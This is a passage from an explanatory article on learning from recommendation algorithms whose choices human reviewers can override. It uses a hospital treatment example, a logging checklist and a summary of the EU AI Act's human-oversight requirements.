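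The error is easy to fix in this case. Dividing by the probabilities with which users actually got each option, 0.35 and 0.65, gives the correct 40% and 30%. Plain success rates would also have been correct, because the reviewer vetoed at random.

#### When vetoes follow a hidden risk

Doctors do not veto treatments at random. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are at high risk, which the doctor can see but the system does not record. The algorithm picks treatment A with probability 0.7, and the doctor replaces it with B for every high-risk patient. Again, 35% of patients get A.

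| Patients | Success on A | Success on B | Chance of getting A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk (half) | 60% | 55% | 70% |
| High risk (half) | 20% | 35% | 0% |
| Everyone | 40% | 45% | 35% |

The doctor is right to intervene, since high-risk patients do better on B. But now only low-risk patients get A, so A appears to succeed in 60% of cases, while B, which gets all the high-risk patients, appears to succeed in about 40%. Using the correct overall probabilities of receiving A (0.35) and B (0.65) doesn't change these estimates. If the hospital trusted them, removed the doctor's veto and gave everyone A, the success rate would fall from about 47% to 40%.

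Keeping a record of the algorithm's original picks allows a fair comparison, because the algorithm made them at random. When it picks A, low-risk patients get A, the doctor switches high-risk patients to B, and 47.5% succeed overall. When it picks B, everyone gets B and 45% succeed. Picking A is therefore better as long as the doctor can veto it, although giving everyone A would be worse than giving everyone B.

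Della Penna argues that designers must decide what the system should learn before they choose an algorithm. If doctors will keep their veto, the system should learn which recommendation leads to the best results. Learning which treatment is best without the veto requires stronger assumptions.

A standard method divides the difference in results by the share of patients whose treatment depended on the pick. Here that gives 2.5 points divided by one half, or a five-point advantage for A. This is correct for low-risk patients, but over all patients A is five points worse. The estimate applies to all patients only if the difference between the treatments is unrelated to the doctor's vetoes, and that assumption fails when the doctor has useful private knowledge.

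The doctor's preference can reveal some of the information missing from the records. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) discusses estimating a treatment's effect separately for patients inclined to choose different treatments, and proposes using data on which treatments they actually took. *Blessing from Human-AI Interaction* (2022) develops an algorithm that takes the human's choice as an input. In the example, a hospital could ask the doctor to choose a treatment before seeing the algorithm's pick, as Festor and colleagues did with doses. Those choices would separate the low-risk patients from the high-risk ones, but would not show how high-risk patients fare on A, because none of those patients receive it.

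### What a system must log

To learn from decisions that people can override, a system needs to record:

- the information about the user or patient exactly as the algorithm had it at the time, since a database may change before the algorithm learns from it;
- the options that were available, including any restrictions from a filter or an editor;
- the algorithm's original pick, the probability of each option, and the version of the model;
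- the option the person actually got, kept separate from the original pick;
- who reviewed the choice and when, whether they changed it, and their reason, including any risk they noticed that was not in the data;
- any known rule or probability that determined which choices reviewers saw or replaced;
- the outcome and when it arrived, with the same waiting period for every option.

MSN's system waited ten minutes for each result before learning from it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that without the same waiting period for every result, quick clicks on clickbait can temporarily make it look better than other stories.

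An organisation can also use these records to check its reviewers. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers clear rules on when to override, feedback on how their decisions turned out, and a way to justify overrides. They also recommend monitoring the combined results of the human and the AI, because people can make unfair decisions when they override a fair algorithm.

### What the EU AI Act requires

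Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine too readily. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and stop the system. For most systems, the Act does not require a person to approve each decision.

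The requirement covers stand-alone systems in listed areas, which, according to the National Law Review, include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery. A bandit that decides who sees a job advertisement could be covered, but an ordinary music or video recommender is not in a listed area. An algorithm that assigns patients to treatments in a trial is not automatically covered, and whether it is may depend on whether it counts as part of a medical device.

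The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. Leaseurope, a leasing trade association, reports that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Overseers need the power to intervene that Article 14 gives them, but the experiments suggest that this power alone will not ensure good decisions. Awareness may not be enough either. Gaudeul and colleagues told participants what kind of AI they had, yet those with the biased AI rated it just as fair as the other participants rated theirs. Providers could test oversight by inserting known bad choices into a simulated version of the system and measuring how many the overseers stop, how quickly they act, and how many good choices they reject.
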